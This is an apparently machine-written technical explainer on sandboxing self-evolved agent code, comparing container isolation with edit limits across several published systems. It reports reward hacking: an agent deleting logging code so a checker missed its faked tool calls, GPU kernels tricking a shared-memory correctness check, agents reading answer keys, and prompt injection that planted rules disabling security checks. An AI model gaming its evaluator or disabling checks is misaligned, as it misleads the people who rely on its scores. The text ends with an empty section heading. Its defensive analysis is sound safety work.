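# Sandboxing Evolved Code in Agent Harnesses: Containers, Docker Sockets and Host Networking

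## Evolved code and what a container isolates

An AI agent that writes software combines a language model with a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, gives it tools, keeps its memory and runs its commands. Engineers write most harnesses, but in a growing number of research systems a model rewrites the harness, runs the new version on a set of tasks, scores it and builds on the versions that do well. Evolved code is the code this loop produces. Often no person reads it before it runs, so researchers run it inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change and reach. The sandbox is commonly a Linux container, but a few ordinary container settings undo most of the protection.

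*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts the editable parts of a harness into four groups: context and state (what the model sees and remembers), agent control (turn limits, loop detection), the action interface (which turns the model's output into shell commands and file edits), and verification and recovery (the checks before the agent stops). All of these are ordinary program code, and a change to any of them stays in force for later tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this persistence to distinguish agents that change themselves from agents that only change the project they are working on. A bad change to the harness can run again in every descendant, so it can do more damage than a bad script that runs once.

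### One turn of the loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows the whole cycle. It begins with a single coding agent, a Python repository built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has one tool for running commands in Bash, the usual Linux command line, and another for viewing and editing files. Each turn has five steps.

1. Choose a parent. An outer program picks one version from the archive of earlier agents. A version's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but never reach zero.
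2. Write a change. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one feature to add, receives that proposal back as a task description, and edits a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
3. Run it. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows that it can still edit a codebase, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
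4. Score it. The share of tasks solved becomes the child's score.
5. Archive it. Children that compile and can still edit code join the archive. The program discards the rest.

One run of 80 turns took about two weeks and raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 20.0% to 50.0%.

Every such system has three roles. The orchestrator is the trusted program that starts each generation (one round of the loop), collects the results and decides which versions to keep. The evolved agent is the version that the model has written. The evaluator runs the tasks and computes the score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot change how the archive works or how parents are chosen, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might allow this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) separates the roles more sharply, in a loop that evolves prompts rather than program code.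 Only the orchestrator has tools. The models that diagnose failures and draft changes can only return text, so no component can both propose a change and apply it. This separation is harder to keep when the loop evolves a program, because testing a program means executing it.

Evolved code runs at two points in each turn. The child runs when the evaluator tests it, and the parent, which is usually evolved code too after the first generation, runs when it writes the child. Sandboxing only the tests would leave the writing step uncovered. Zhang and colleagues put both steps in sandboxes with strict time limits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later system of the same type that runs both steps in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files.

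### Permission to edit and permission to act

An edit control limits which files or components the model may change, while a run-time control limits what code can read, write, call or consume as it executes. A permitted edit can produce code that uses every permission of the process running it, so an edit control cannot substitute for a run-time control, although designers sometimes treat it as one.

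Restricting a model's edits to one file limits where it can add code, but not what that code can do. Linux decides what a program may do from the user account it runs under, the privileges attached to the process, and the files and network connections within its reach, regardless of which files the model was allowed to edit. Suppose a designer lets the model change only the file-editing tool. When the harness starts, it loads that tool into the same process as everything else, so one new line in the tool can open any file that the process can open, start another program or send data over any connection the process can make. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this file is `tools/edit.py`, which already imports Python's standard module for launching other programs.

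Edit controls can reduce token use and make changes easier for a person to review. Shah and Kathrotia compared two ways of evolving a small harness on 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks. A harness that the model rewrote freely solved 17 tasks at about 452,000 tokens each. One that changed a single module at a time, with a check after each change, solved 16 at about 47,000. A difference of one task in 40 means little, but a tenfold difference in token use is a good reason to keep edits small. Neither benefit affects what the code can reach at run time.

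The gap matters most for the files that produce the score. An edit control may stop the model from changing the grading script, but the evolved program can still overwrite the script when it runs if the process has write access to it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) notes this problem in an earlier system that it uses as a baseline, whose code has no hard constraint protecting the grading files. The protection has to come from outside the harness, because the harness itself is being revised. Shah and Kathrotia generalize this into a rule that a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, grader or logs, and that no version may give itself wider file, network or program-launching access than its parent had.

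*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models improve harnesses, uses both controls. The edit control lets the model that rewrites the harness read past runs, expected answers and validation scores, but write only to the harness and its own workbench. Each test run then receives a frozen copy of the harness, a version of the task without its answers, and a fresh workspace. The answers, the rewriting model's notes and the held-out tasks are absent from that environment, so evolved code can't find them there even if the edit rules let through code that searches for them.

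### How a container works

According to *Running containers*, a guide to Docker's widely used container software, a container is a process that runs on a host machine rather than a separate computer inside it. The Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs as root (the Linux administrator account), sets up the process and has the kernel restrict it. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files, send network traffic or start other programs. A container combines several separate kernel features, each covering a different kind of access.

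Namespaces control what a process can see. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a shared system resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types, covering file mounts, process IDs, network devices and ports, user IDs, hostnames, message queues, clocks and the root of the resource-control tree. A program in its own process namespace cannot see the host's other programs, and a program in its own mount namespace sees only the files that the operator has put there. Namespaces do not protect anything the operator makes visible to the container. Leaving out a namespace also reduces the protection. Host networking, for example, shares the host's network stack with the container. Docker allows outgoing connections by default even when a container has its own network stack.

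Control groups, or cgroups, measure and cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic that a group of processes uses. They can stop one container from starving the rest of the machine, but they don't restrict which data a program can access. They cap nothing until someone sets a limit, and Docker sets no memory or processor limit by default.

Capabilities divide the powers of root into named pieces. Docker's tables list 14 that a container keeps by default and 27 that it lacks unless the operator adds them. The missing ones include loading kernel modules, rebooting the machine and setting its clock. The 14 defaults are still considerable, and include bypassing ordinary file permissions and changing who owns a file. The default user inside a container is root, and according to Docker's security documentation, the feature that maps this root to a harmless account on the host is off by default.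 The "privileged" setting grants every capability and gives the container nearly the same access as a program running outside it.

Seccomp filters restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Docker's default profile is an allowlist that blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, which keeps programs from reaching rarely used and risky parts of the kernel. The profile has to allow the calls that open files and connect to servers because almost all software needs them, and the filter cannot distinguish a legitimate file read from a harmful one.

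The container's files come from an image, a fixed template that holds an operating system's files and the software to run. The container also gets a writable layer on top of the image, which disappears when someone removes the container. This suits evolution because each generation can start from identical files and leave nothing behind. It works only if the orchestrator starts a new container each time, since a reused container still holds whatever earlier code wrote to it.

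A bind mount bypasses the container's writable layer. It makes a directory or file on the host visible inside the container, and the container can write to it unless the operator makes the mount read-only. Changes appear on the host immediately and remain after the container is gone. The defaults therefore typically let a root process that can bypass file permissions rewrite everything in the mounted directory, no matter who owns it. A read-only mount prevents this but still exposes the contents. Mounting the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon, gives the container control over the host. The same rules apply to a devcontainer, which is a container that provides a development environment defined by a file in the code repository.

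All of these features depend on the kernel, which the container shares with the host, so the contained program constantly calls the same code that enforces the boundary. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for AI agents, concludes that agents running generated code need more than a standard container, because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel, as containers do, place the boundary inside a programming language's runtime, or have their own kernel, as virtual machines do, including small, fast-starting microVMs.

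Docker describes containers as "by default, quite secure", especially for processes that do not run as root. That seems fair for a web server whose code somebody chose and tested. Evolved code has not been vetted that way, so the defaults (root, an open network, no memory limit) look permissive for it. In practice, evolved code could do most of its potential damage through access that someone granted on purpose, and exploiting a kernel flaw would be unusual.

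### Blast radius

In security engineering, a program's blast radius is everything it could damage, read or misuse if it behaved as badly as its permissions allow, regardless of how likely that is. For evolved code, the blast radius consists of six items.

| Item | What evolved code could do | What an ordinary Docker container leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, alter or delete data | The container's own files, plus every bind mount, writable unless set otherwise |
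| Credentials | Use keys and passwords to act as their owner | Any key in a mounted directory or in a variable passed from the host |
| Network | Fetch material, send data out, reach internal services | Outgoing connections |
| Host control | Start privileged programs or reconfigure the machine | No direct control, but a root user and a shared kernel |
| Compute | Exhaust memory, processor time or a paid account | No memory or processor limit, and no time limit |
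| Scores and archive | Falsify results or plant code that later generations inherit | Whatever the orchestrator places within reach |

An agent that calls a commercial language model needs an API key or a proxy that holds the key for it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the function that calls the model is in `coding_agent.py`, a file the agent rewrites. In a design like that, evolved code has access to the key unless a proxy outside the sandbox holds it. Keys can also enter a container by accident, because Docker copies in the host's current value when an operator names an environment variable without giving it a value.

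Compute limits belong partly in the harness and partly in the sandbox. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that production harnesses cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the total time, since an agent loop without caps can cycle indefinitely. If those caps are in evolved code, the next generation can remove them. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system of several evolving agents that keeps one such limit outside the evolved code. The system does each grading run in a separate process that stops after a set time, 300 seconds by default.

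The last row of the table has no counterpart in ordinary software. Scores and archives decide which code runs next, so damage to them also affects later versions. Every version in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a bad version admitted in turn 12 could produce offspring in turn 60. Shah and Kathrotia add that when researchers tighten the safety rules partway through, the scores already in the archive still reflect the old rules, and selection can keep favouring unsafe older versions until someone retests them.

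### Three sources of harm

Mistakes are the most common source of harmful code. A model may write a loop that never ends or a clean-up command that points at the wrong directory. It may also invent the name of a software package, and *SideKernel* lists malware installed through such invented names among the risks of coding agents. Evolutionary search routinely produces broken programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's last step is partly meant to discard them, but they have already run by then.

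Score-seeking behaviour, also called reward hacking, means raising the score without doing the task. The model doesn't need to plan it, because selection keeps whatever scores highest, and a shortcut that one version finds by chance becomes the starting point for the next. Wahi found agents with a 100% pass rate that had read cached answer keys from their environment; their true rate was about 68%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding agents that fetched a project's published fix and built their own patch from it. The remedy was to cut the containers off at run time from the places where the fixes were available.

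Run-time controls do not catch every case. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the model wrote made-up tool results as plain text without running any tool. The agent's code logged special markers whenever a tool ran, and the checker treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of a fake tool call. One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the fault. Against explicit instructions, it had deleted the code that logged the markers, so the checker could not detect the fake calls. The checker was vulnerable because it relied on evidence from the program it was judging. No container setting would have helped, since the deleted lines were in the agent's own code, which it was free to edit.

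Outsiders can manipulate an agent through bug reports, repositories, web pages and anything else it reads during a task. Hiding instructions for a model in such text is called prompt injection. In a self-modifying system, the effect can persist. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules into its harness that switched off security checks, such as verifying the identity of websites. The rules also applied to later tasks that nobody had tampered with.

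Telling these sources apart afterwards can be difficult. A deleted results file might be a mistake, an attempt to score higher or an attack. A run-time boundary makes the question less urgent because it blocks operations, such as writing to a read-only mount, whatever the reason for them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, bases its first layer of defence on the same reasoning. If an injected instruction makes an agent run malicious commands, the damage stays inside the sandbox. Most other defences need a person or program to recognise bad code first. Instructions in the prompt are weaker still, and Shah and Kathrotia point to agents that read leaked solutions even though the prompt forbade it.

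The child's code leaves the sandbox by design. The orchestrator copies it into the archive as a text file, and no kernel feature will block the copy, even if the code is a harness that skips a security check. The next time that harness runs, it has whatever permissions the run gives it. The sandbox boundary therefore has to hold in every generation, including those that look harmless, and the evaluator has to take its evidence from outside the code it scores.

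## Agentic Harness Engineering and the AI CUDA Engineer: limits on editing

Two published systems strictly limited what a model could edit, but those limits did not fully restrict what the resulting code could do. Agentic Harness Engineering, from April 2026, lets a model rewrite most of a coding agent's harness but not the files used to measure the result. Its evolved tools run in a process that holds an API key. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from February 2025, had models write small programs for graphics processors, which the company's own software then tested. Some of those programs passed a correctness test without doing the work, although none could edit the test.

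### What the evolving agent may change

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe a loop with three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose weights stay fixed. A Code Agent attempts tasks. An Agent Debugger reads the records of those attempts and reports on why they failed, and an Evolve Agent edits the harness in response. The harness starts with a single tool, which runs shell commands. From there the Evolve Agent can add or change seven types of component, all of them files in one directory called the workspace:

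- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task
- tool descriptions, the text that explains each tool to the model
- tool implementations, the Python code that runs when the model calls a tool
- middleware, Python code that runs at set points in the agent's loop and can alter what passes through
- skills, reusable workflows that the agent loads when they are relevant
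- sub-agent configurations, which define helper agents with their own context
- long-term memory, notes that persist from one session to the next

Tool implementations and middleware are program code, while the other five components are mostly text and settings. This difference offers limited protection because the Code Agent has a shell, and a sentence in the system prompt can lead the model to run any command the shell permits.

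The Evolve Agent may write only inside the workspace. The run records, the tracer (which logs what the agent does), the verifier (which decides whether a task passed) and the model settings are read-only, and the agent may not delete the original rules in the system prompt. Lin and colleagues explain that an unconstrained agent could raise its score by disabling the verifier, swapping the model or increasing the reasoning budget. Any of these would invalidate the experiment, because the improvement would no longer come from the harness. These limits protect the measurement but do not address what a tool can do to the machine it runs on.

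The Evolve Agent's prompt states its limits as instructions, such as "Modify ONLY files under `workspace/`". It also has the agent save a list of its changes in the directory above the workspace, so the agent's process must be able to write somewhere outside it. Mounting the verifier and the run records read-only would be a stronger barrier. File permissions can't enforce some of the other instructions, such as the bans on hardcoding solutions for particular tasks and on working out the test cases from past runs. Both bans concern what the code contains, so a person or another model has to read the code to enforce them.

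### Predictions, commits and rollbacks

In each iteration, the Code Agent first attempts every task at least twice. From the second iteration on, the loop compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits and reverts the edits that failed. The Agent Debugger then writes its reports, the Evolve Agent makes new changes, and the loop records the new version.

Every logical change is a separate Git commit, so a person can see which lines changed and restore any file. Each change also has a manifest entry that lists the changed files, the failures that prompted the edit, their likely cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of results tests both predictions.

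Lin and colleagues ran ten iterations on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with two attempts per task. The run took about 32 hours and raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, or from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts. The best human-designed harness in the comparison, OpenAI's Codex, reached 71.9%.

Thirteen extra successes is a modest gain, and chance probably explains some of it. The 77.0% is the score of the best version from the whole run, which was picked using the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks were not used in the evolution, the new harness solved 75.6% and the original 75.2%. This is no real difference in success, though the new harness used 12% fewer tokens. More encouragingly, it raised the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of three models from other developers by between 5.1 and 10.1 percentage points without further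 evolution.

The manifests also show how accurately the Evolve Agent predicted the effects of its edits. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% went from failing to passing, and it predicted 51.4% of all fixes. Both figures are about five times better than random guessing. It was much worse at predicting breakages. Only 11.8% of the tasks it flagged as at risk broke, and it predicted 11.1% of all breakages, about twice the random rate.

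These breakages were all failed tasks, which are the only harm the loop measures. A leaked key or an unwanted network connection doesn't change a task's result, so the loop wouldn't revert an edit for causing one.

### Where the evolved code runs

The experiment also had a run-time control, separate from the workspace rule. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, hands out the tasks, isolates each attempt and checks the result. Each attempt runs in a new remote sandbox hosted by E2B, which provides sandboxes for AI agents, so that shell commands run in one task cannot affect another. One iteration makes two attempts at each of 89 tasks and therefore needs 178 sandboxes. A sandbox per attempt gives finer isolation than a sandbox per generation. If a tool deletes the wrong directory during one attempt, the next attempt still starts with the files intact.

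A new sandbox limits how long damage lasts, but the code inside can still use whatever the operator supplied, which here included a credential. According to the Evolve Agent's prompt, before the Code Agent begins, the harness sets two environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) to the model provider's API key and address.

According to the prompt, the harness adds its configuration directory to Python's module search path, then imports the evolved tools and middleware from there. Imported modules can read all the environment variables of the process that loads them. An evolved tool can therefore read the key unless something removes it first, whether the harness process runs inside the sandbox or controls it from outside. Agents generated by SIA, the subject of the next section, also inherit environment variables.

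### A permitted edit that exposes a key

This hypothetical example uses the components and checks that Lin and colleagues describe. Suppose several tasks fail because a program cannot find a setting it needs. The Agent Debugger identifies missing configuration as the cause, and the Evolve Agent adds a common kind of diagnostic helper to the shell tool. Whenever a command fails, the tool now also outputs the current directory, the installed software versions and the environment variables.

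| Check on the edit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Is the changed file inside the workspace? | Yes, it is a tool implementation |
| Are the verifier, tracer, run records and model settings unchanged? | Yes |
| Is the Python valid, and is the tool registered correctly? | Yes |
| Does the manifest cite real failures and predict which tasks will improve? | Yes |
| Do more tasks pass in the next round? | Yes, so the edit stays |

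The edit is reasonable and made without harmful intent, but the first time a command fails, the tool prints the API key along with everything else. The harness sends this output to the model provider as part of the conversation in the next request. The tracer also records the output and copies it to Langfuse, which stores and displays such records. The Agent Debugger may then quote it in a report for the next Evolve Agent.

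A stricter edit rule would have trouble catching this. The agent is supposed to improve the file, and a scan for the key's variable name would find nothing because the tool copies every variable without naming any. A careful reviewer might notice, but the loop runs unattended, and evolved tools can grow long. In the real experiment, the shell tool reached 1,364 lines and automatically searched files near each command for hints about what the task required. That feature is legitimate, but it meant the tool was reading material the model had not asked for.

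Rollback would not undo the leak either. If the edit hurt performance, Git would restore the old tool, but the key would still be in the traces and the provider's logs, so the operator would have to revoke it. If the key were kept in a proxy outside the sandbox, the tool could not print it.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks "a complete guardrail stack" and describe it as a controlled research prototype. They list stronger misuse prevention among the work still to do.

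### The AI CUDA Engineer

The AI CUDA Engineer is much older and its models are long out of date, but it is still a useful case because its edit limits were tighter and the failure became public. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel that containers share.

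*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as a function with explicit parameters, then translate that function into a GPU kernel. An evolutionary loop then tries to make the kernel faster. In each round, the system shows several models up to five correct kernels from earlier rounds, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models propose new ones. The system then compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The tasks were the 250 operations in KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels.

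In the evolutionary loop, the models wrote and revised GPU kernels, while Sakana's software compiled, tested and timed them. No model had permission to change the evaluator.

Sakana announced on 20 February 2025 that the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. It reported that some kernels were at least 50 times faster. On the project page, Lange and colleagues highlighted speedups of 381 and 147 times for two operations and released about 30,000 kernels under the title "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

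Within four days, third parties had failed to verify the speedups and Sakana had issued a correction, according to an update to the technology site Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found loopholes in the benchmark's tasks, many of which Sakana said it had since closed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work, and credited a Twitter user with spotting the memory problem.

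### Passing a check without editing it

The evaluator had to run each GPU kernel to test it. Sakana's software loaded the compiled kernel with PyTorch's tools for C++ code, which normally load it into the running Python program. That program could then run the PyTorch version of the same operation and compare the two outputs. This is fast and convenient, but the code under test shares memory with the code that judges it, so a candidate can influence the test result without changing the evaluator's source code.

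Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes a common form of the problem. Some GPU kernels did no computation but still passed, because the evaluator read their output from the same region of memory as the reference answer and so compared the correct answer with itself. A kernel that does nothing also finishes almost immediately, so it gets an excellent speed score. In an evolutionary loop like Sakana's, such a kernel would then be one of the examples shown to the models in the next round.

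A container around the whole evaluation would not have prevented this. It would have protected the host, but the GPU kernel and the correctness check would still have been inside it together. Sakana described the system as finding ways to "trick the verification sandbox", so calling the test environment a sandbox did not guarantee that it separated the two. Running the agent and the evaluator in separate sandboxes would help, provided the evaluator also kept its reference answers out of the candidate's memory.

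Other loopholes had nothing to do with memory. In Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (September 2025) explain that some KernelBench tasks contained redundant operations, and that the outputs of others hardly varied between tests. A kernel could skip work or assume particular inputs and still give the expected answer. Preventing this requires better tests, since the program stays within its permissions and no run-time boundary would catch it.

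The paper also reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when the researchers excluded the contaminated tasks. Some cheating kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. These averages come from a different version and set of tasks than February's median of 1.52, so they do not directly correct it. That median may have looked believable because a minority of absurd results has little effect on a median.

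### What later kernel benchmarks changed

The revised paper introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests each GPU kernel from several starting states and on several input configurations. It estimates running time in more than one way and covers the backward pass, the calculations used to train a neural network. These changes make it harder for a kernel to succeed by fitting a single test case. Lange and colleagues also had language models screen proposed kernels before running them on a GPU. This raised the share of working kernels in forward-pass tasks from 55–70% to 80–85%. The screening would be a weak defence against cheating, because the three models were right only 73% to 82% of the time and were meant to find ordinary compilation, memory and numerical errors.

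Later designers paid more attention to the memory and clocks that candidates share with the evaluator. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports agents whose code bypassed the timer, or saved a result during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Its test software gives the candidate copies of the inputs and moves the data to a new memory address on every repetition, so the candidate can't use an old address to look up a saved answer. A language model also reviews the code. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI chips other than GPUs, includes such protections in its specification and rejects any run whose timing or profiling tools are no longer trustworthy.

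*CANN Bench* also prohibits submissions that just call a ready-made library version of the operation. This rule is an edit control, and on its own it depends on someone detecting violations. On dedicated evaluation machines, the benchmark can add a run-time control by preparing the software so that submissions do not silently fall back on the preinstalled versions.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) trains models to write GPU kernels. It runs each evaluation job in its own process and adds checks for cheating. The processes are separate mainly because faulty GPU code often crashes, and one crash should not stop the whole service. This separation protects other jobs well, but it does less to stop a candidate from tampering with its own score if the correctness check runs in the same job.

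Another approach is to hide information from the agents. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents optimize GPU code, the agents have no access to the answers, the evaluation code, the private test cases or each other's work. The program that verifies results uses no language model, and a separate model looks for bugs that the tests might miss. Hiding the evaluator makes it hard for an agent to study the test and target a weakness, but it is less effective against evolution, which can find a weakness by chance.

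For that reason, it helps to check scores against tasks the loop never sees. If the visible score rises while performance on these held-out tasks stays flat or falls, the agent has probably learned to exploit the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method on thousands of runs in GPU programming and algorithm design, with three frontier models and five agent configurations.

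Some measurement errors involve no cheating. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which uses 50 KernelBench tasks, found that when agents worked for long periods, running times varied more than assumed in the original benchmark. It switched from the mean time to the median to reduce the effect of brief system delays. Otherwise, a loop that keeps the fastest version would sometimes select one because of a lucky measurement.

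### What edit control can guarantee

Limiting edits makes gains easier to attribute. The Evolve Agent in Agentic Harness Engineering was not supposed to touch the model settings or the verifier, so a higher score should reflect a change in the harness. Keeping the components in separate files also let Lin and colleagues add one evolved component at a time to the original harness. Long-term memory alone raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 75.3%, tools alone to 73.0% and middleware alone to 71.9%. The evolved system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The attribution is approximate, since the three separate gains add up to 11.1 points while the complete harness gained 7.3.

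A cautious designer could let the loop edit only memory, which is text and produced the largest gain of any single component. This might keep much of the benefit without loading new Python into the harness process. The Code Agent would still have its shell, so the sandbox would have to be just as strong, but there would be less unreviewed code.

Changes to files under version control can also be reversed, which is valuable when most regressions are unexpected. Reverting the files does not recall messages already sent, undo the copying of data or recover money already spent on model calls.

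Edit control can stop a model from rewriting the evaluator directly if file permissions enforce it. In the AI CUDA Engineer, the evaluator gave wrong answers even though its code was still what Sakana had written. Because the code was unchanged, people could find the flaw and fix it. If the models had also been able to rewrite the evaluator, investigators would first have had to establish which version produced each score.

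*HarnessX* (2026) describes a harness with more precise edit controls but the same gap. New code can attach at only eight points, each with its own list of permitted changes. For example, code that runs just before a tool call may alter the tool's input and an approval flag, while code that runs at the end of a step may alter nothing. The harness raises an error if code breaks these rules. However, the rules apply only to the data that passes through each point, so ordinary Python attached there could still open a file or read an environment variable. The system is also more permissive than Agentic Harness Engineering about which parts of the harness can be edited. Its edits range across nine areas, including the execution environment, the evaluation of results and the safety controls.

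## SIA: the same generated agent with and without a container

SIA, which the company Hexo Labs released in May 2026, writes a new agent program in each generation. By default, the program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A command-line option runs it in a Docker container with no network instead. The generated code can be identical in both cases, so comparing them shows how much of the damage the code could do depends on the run-time control.

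### Three agents and the files they leave

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three agents. The Meta-Agent reads the task description and any example code, then writes the first version of a target agent, which attempts the task. The Feedback-Agent reads the target's source code, its scores and a log of every prompt, model response and tool result, and writes the next version. It can instead train the target's language model and leave the code unchanged. In the experiments, the Meta-Agent and Feedback-Agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the target used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

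The LawBench task here was to match each Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. The first target agent was right 13.5% of the time. Code changes raised this to 50.0%, and training the model raised it to 70.1%. The last figure may be inflated, because the training rewards appear to have come from the same test cases as the reported score. Training also produces more evolved code, because the model wrote whole solution scripts and each one had to run before it could earn a reward.

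Each generation has its own folder. According to Hexo AI's *SIA (Self-Improving AI)*, the guide in the project's public repository, the folder holds `target_agent.py` (the program), `agent_execution.json` (the log of its attempt) and, from the second generation on, `improvement.md` (the reasons for the changes).

### The two modes compared

Hebbar and colleagues write that each generation runs "inside a sandbox" with read-only access to the dataset and a writable working directory. In the released software, sandboxing seems to depend on an option. *Security Model*, a file in a fork of SIA (a copy of the repository under another account), describes two modes. The default, `--sandbox none`, starts the target agent as an ordinary subprocess, and `--sandbox docker` runs it in a container. The file gives Hexo's address for vulnerability reports. *SIA Threat Model & Security*, written for a separate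 Rust version of SIA, describes the same two modes.

Hexo's user guides do not list the option. It is missing from the full argument table in *SIA (Self-Improving Auto-researcher)*, the package page for version 0.2.1 (released on 27 May 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for sia-agent*, 2026). The common flags listed in the repository guide and on the package page for *SIA* 0.5.1, a later release, also omit it. The comparison below therefore uses the fork and the Rust port. Someone who follows Hexo's guides would most likely use the default mode without learning that there is another.

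| Item | Direct mode (default) | Docker mode |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the user can read or change | Dataset read-only, working directory writable, no other host files |
| Credentials | All environment variables, including API keys, plus keys stored in the user's files | No environment variables from the host |
| Network | The internet, the local network and services on the same machine | None |
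| Host control | Anything the user's account may do, including starting containers if it has that right | No direct control, but a shared kernel |
| Compute | No caps | Caps on memory and processor use, none listed for disk space or running time |
| Scores and archive | Grading script, answers and earlier generations | Whatever is in the two mounted directories |

*Security Model* rates the risk as high in direct mode and low in Docker mode. That seems about right for the target agent. Docker mode keeps evolved code away from most of what it could damage by mistake, and the remaining danger comes mainly from the writable directory and the shared kernel.

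The credentials row reads as it does because a new process receives a copy of its parent's environment variables unless the parent specifies otherwise. Hexo tells users to export API keys in the terminal before starting SIA, so in direct mode every generated agent inherits them, including keys it doesn't need. In one example on the page for *SIA* 0.5.1, the Meta-Agent uses Claude and the target agent uses a model hosted by the cloud company Nebius, so the user exports a key for each. If this version still works as *Security Model* describes, the target agent receives the Anthropic key as well as its own.

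SIA could easily narrow this. In version 0.5.1, the settings for each model provider name the variable that holds its key, so the orchestrator could pass only that variable. The target would still have one working key, and in direct mode it could read any others the user keeps in files.

Direct mode also exposes the grading files to the target agent. SIA keeps the correct answers in `data/private`, and according to the 0.2.1 page, the model receives no information about this folder, which "prevents cheating". But the target agent runs under the account that owns the folder, so a program that searches the directories around its dataset could find the answers by accident, and selection would then favour that program. In version 0.5.1, the grading script for a custom task is in `data/public` with the task's inputs, where a target agent in direct mode could overwrite it.

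A read-only mount prevents the overwriting, but it hides the answers only if the orchestrator mounts `data/public` alone, not the whole `data` folder. This matters more in SIA than in a system that changes only code. Hebbar and colleagues warn that SIA's code changes and model training both optimize against the same fixed grader, so the result can look strong on that grader and be fragile elsewhere.

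### What a virtual environment separates

SIA also creates a Python virtual environment for each run, which *SIA (Self-Improving Auto-researcher)* labels "Isolated Python environment". A virtual environment is a folder of installed packages that Python searches instead of the system's, so that one project's package versions don't conflict with another's.

A virtual environment is useful, but it provides no security boundary. It creates no namespace, system-call filter or separate user account, so the kernel gives the program the same access as anything else the user starts.

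SIA creates one environment for each run, and all the generations in that run share it. In direct mode, a target agent could alter an installed package, and later generations would load the altered copy. Restoring an older `target_agent.py` would not repair the package. Version 0.5.1 can also install a list of packages for each generation when the operator supplies an agent made of several files. Installing a Python package can run code from that package with the permissions of whoever starts the installation.

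### A hosted model and a container with no network

SIA's default target model is Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on remote servers. The 0.2.1 page lists a missing `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` as a common reason target agents fail. Docker mode supplies no key and no network connection, and neither *Security Model* nor the Rust port's threat model describes an exception for model calls. As documented, a target agent that relies on Claude would fail at its first request in Docker mode.

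The mode suits generated programs that can work without a hosted model. On LawBench, later generations built a conventional text classifier based on short character sequences, which can train on an ordinary processor without a network connection. However, Hebbar and colleagues also describe using the classifier to re-rank the language model's suggestions, which requires the model. An operator could try running a model inside the container, but gpt-oss-120b needs a large GPU, and neither document mentions giving the container access to one.

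This conflict probably explains part of why direct mode is the default. A newcomer trying one of the four bundled tasks needs model calls to work, and in direct mode they do without further setup. The conflict also makes the safer Docker mode impractical for many of the agents SIA is meant to produce. A user who sees every model call fail in Docker mode has an obvious reason to turn it off.

Docker warns of the same problem in its own sandboxes, where a network policy that allows only package repositories also blocks a coding agent from reaching its model. Some setups fall between full network access and none. NanoClaw, a system that runs agents in containers, can send all their traffic through a gateway that handles credentials, and Docker's *Default security posture* describes a proxy on the host that adds keys to outgoing requests. HyperAgents, a related self-improving system, is more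 permissive and shares the host's network.

### Bypassed permission prompts

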